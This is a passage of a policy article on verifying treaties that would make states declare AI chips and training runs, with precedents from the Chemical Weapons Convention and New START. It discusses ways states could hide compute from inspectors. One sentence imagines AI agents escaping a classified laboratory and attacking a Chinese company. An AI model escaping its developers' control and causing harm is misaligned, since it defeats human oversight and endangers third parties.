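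A small percentage error in this count could conceal a large computer. If a country should have five million H100-equivalents and inspectors know the figure to within 5%, the uncertainty is 250,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times the capacity of El Capitan. Sales records can reduce this uncertainty, but they are less useful for tracking chips that are smuggled or that China makes for itself.

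Power monitoring can reveal a building that appears in no records, but it works poorly for small sites. Ansari cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, a public language model from 2022. That averages 150 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out on a military base. He also finds no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other heavy computing as AI training. Such errors are an obvious problem at a laboratory that simulates nuclear weapons.

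Software can try to distinguish AI training from other computing jobs by their power use, network traffic and chip activity. In tests on a research computer's records, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Suppose a weapons laboratory runs 1,000 jobs, ten of them AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time for both kinds. It would flag nine or ten of the training jobs and about 50 other jobs. Each false alarm would lead inspectors to ask about a classified simulation. The laboratory could also disguise its training runs, and nobody has systematically tested the software against such deception.

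On a managed-access visit to a data centre, inspectors could count racks, read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and look at the cables, all with the screens covered. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so if a ministry declared that a cluster only ran models, inspectors could use the cables to check whether its network was too slow for training. This check would not help at a cluster declared for training.

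The MIRI draft also lists rerunning declared jobs to check that they were what the operator claimed. Rerunning gives stronger evidence, but inspectors would need the code and data, so it is unsuitable for classified work unless a trusted machine could rerun the jobs without revealing either.

A meter on the chip could report the number of operations and nothing else. Ansari compares three designs. One spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each able to block the chip's work when a licence runs out. Ten thousand of these circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would use only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. The cheapest design would use the performance counters already in H100s, but engineers built these to find faults, and an owner can access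 them through the chip's basic software.

Ansari argues that treaty hardware needs to show signs of tampering, not make tampering impossible. This standard makes sense for a state that would face serious consequences if inspectors caught it. It doesn't address an army's fear that the meter could leak secrets or switch off its computers. The MIRI draft would allow remote deactivation, whereas NSPM-11, the American memorandum on military AI, does not let even domestic suppliers shut off the Pentagon's models. A military meter would therefore have to record activity without being able to interfere with the computers it monitors.

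### What one per cent could hide

Chipmakers had sold about 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to the Epoch AI estimate cited earlier. If states declared 99% of them, 202,000 would be missing. At 35% utilisation, those chips could perform the following amount of computation in 90 days:

202,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP

This is 55 times the EU threshold and more than five times the threshold in California's SB 53. To be sure that no one could reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days with undeclared chips, inspectors would have to account for all but about 37,000 chips, or 0.18% of the stock. For 10^25 FLOP, the margin falls to 3,700 chips, or 0.02%. The stock has grown since 2025, so these percentages are now smaller. Scher and colleagues also argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total.

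The calculation assumes that one government controls all the missing chips and can use them together. If 50 countries each hid an equal share, none could reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but each could pass the EU threshold in 82 days.

Putting the chips together would also make them easier to find. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that Colossus used, 202,000 H100s would draw about 300 megawatts, ten times as much as El Capitan. A government could divide them among 200 sites of about 1,000 chips, with each site using 1.5 megawatts. Training one model over long-distance links between those sites would be slower and harder than training it in one building, but better methods for distributed training would make it easier to hide chips this way.

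A declaration therefore cannot prove that a state has no secret frontier programme, but it can make one smaller, slower or more likely to leave evidence. Its value depends on how well the other methods work at sites of around 1,000 chips, which the MIRI paper treats as uncertain.

### Two treaties that reached military stocks

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gave each member 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it had and where it kept them. Eight countries eventually declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. One was India, which had previously denied having any. Members also declared 97 former production facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checked the stocks at military depots and verified their destruction. The United States was the last country to finish destroying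 its declared stocks, in July 2023.

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The MIRI draft's rule is much weaker, because a single council member could block an inspection. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and admit inspectors only to randomly selected rooms. But in the convention's first 28 years no member requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because an unsuccessful search would embarrass the accuser and invite a request in return.

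Syria shows how a declaration can fail. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors then repeatedly found gaps in its account. In 2017, a joint UN-OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Still, the declaration gave inspectors a specific account to test, and they had supervised the removal of most of the stock.

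Chemical weapons differ from chips because every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to give them up. A country that is about to destroy its stock loses little by revealing where it is. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, is a closer precedent for chips because it let both sides keep most of their weapons, with a limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

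Twice a year the two governments exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and the sides notified each other when they moved or converted one. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. The governments published totals but kept most of the detailed data between themselves.

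Under START I, a 1991 treaty, Washington and Moscow shared even data on missile performance. They exchanged almost all the signals their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the information needed to interpret them. Scher and colleagues suggest that operators could share data about computing jobs in a similar way. The comparison has limits because flight data describes one missile design, while a detailed training log might reveal what an intelligence agency wants its model to do.

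New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the United States then stopped sending its own data.

For about twelve years, two rivals told each other where their nuclear missiles were, so secrecy alone does not make a military register impossible. But the exchange ended because of a war, not a dispute over the data. A similar interruption would do more damage to a chip register, because a list of AI chips would be badly out of date within two or three years, while a list of missile silos remains useful for decades.

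### Objections from defence ministries

Military planners would object that a register of data centres is also a list of targets. The MIRI paper partly confirms this fear, because it counts other states' greater ease in watching and disabling chips in a few declared places as an advantage. The threat of sabotage under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" would add to the fear.

An enemy would learn little from a register about the largest sites, which satellites and power records already reveal, but more about clusters of 1,000 chips in ordinary buildings. A government could protect these clusters by keeping its list secret and handing over a short digital code computed from all the entries. The code reveals nothing about the sites, but it would no longer match the list if anyone later changed an entry. A rival would at first learn only the total, which is much less useful for planning an attack.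 If the rival challenged a particular location, the government would reveal the relevant entry and show that it had declared the site. Arms control researchers have proposed the same technique for nuclear warheads.

Critics can also object that honest states would reveal their chips while cheats hid theirs. The one-per-cent calculation makes this a serious objection. Supporters can reply that states can already hide chips, and that doing so currently breaks no agreement. A false declaration would give other states a specific violation to prove, and give engineers who knew about an undeclared cluster something definite to report. The MIRI draft offers such whistleblowers protection and asylum. This offer might work better in the United States than in China, where an engineer would take a much greater personal risk.

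The United States is the hardest government to persuade because it is ahead. It would have the most chips to declare, and a register might show China how much it needed to build to catch up. MIRI's paper acknowledges that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the full treaty it proposes.

The United States would give up less under a declaration without limits, and it would gain information. Washington has to estimate how many chips China makes and how many its army has. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A verified figure could reveal that he is wrong or, if he is right, prevent the kind of overestimate that drove the missile race of the late 1950s. But a country that is ahead and trusts its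 intelligence services may prefer to keep spying and disclose nothing.

Timing affects all three objections. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments could build them as they recognised how advanced AI affects their power. States could declare a small stock of military chips now while revealing little. Once they have built large classified clusters, they will have more to hide, and inspectors will have to reconstruct years of purchases.

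### Where the talks stand

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release.

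Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed at their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. In his words, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in China's Global Times, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement.

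Neither account includes a promise to declare chips or training runs. The agreement Bessent described concerns how armies use AI, and a rival could not check it by counting computers. The incident channel could be more useful for state programmes. If AI agents escaped from a classified American laboratory and attacked a Chinese company, Washington could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident, but it would have to admit that the laboratory existed.

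The two governments are also competing over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented compute, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the rivalry would not affect the military understanding. A chip register would be harder to separate from the rivalry, because an honest Chinese declaration would show American officials how well their export controls were working. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

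The main new United Nations bodies on AI cannot take up the question. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and it limited both to the non-military domain. In a separate resolution in December 2024, the Assembly asked governments for their views on military AI but did not create a register.

The UN has a register for other military equipment. Since 1992 it has invited governments to report their imports and exports of weapons such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships. Governments may also report what their armed forces own. Reporting is voluntary and nobody inspects the entries. China stopped taking part for about a decade after the United States listed its arms sales to Taiwan, and a register of chips made mostly in Taiwan could run into the same dispute.
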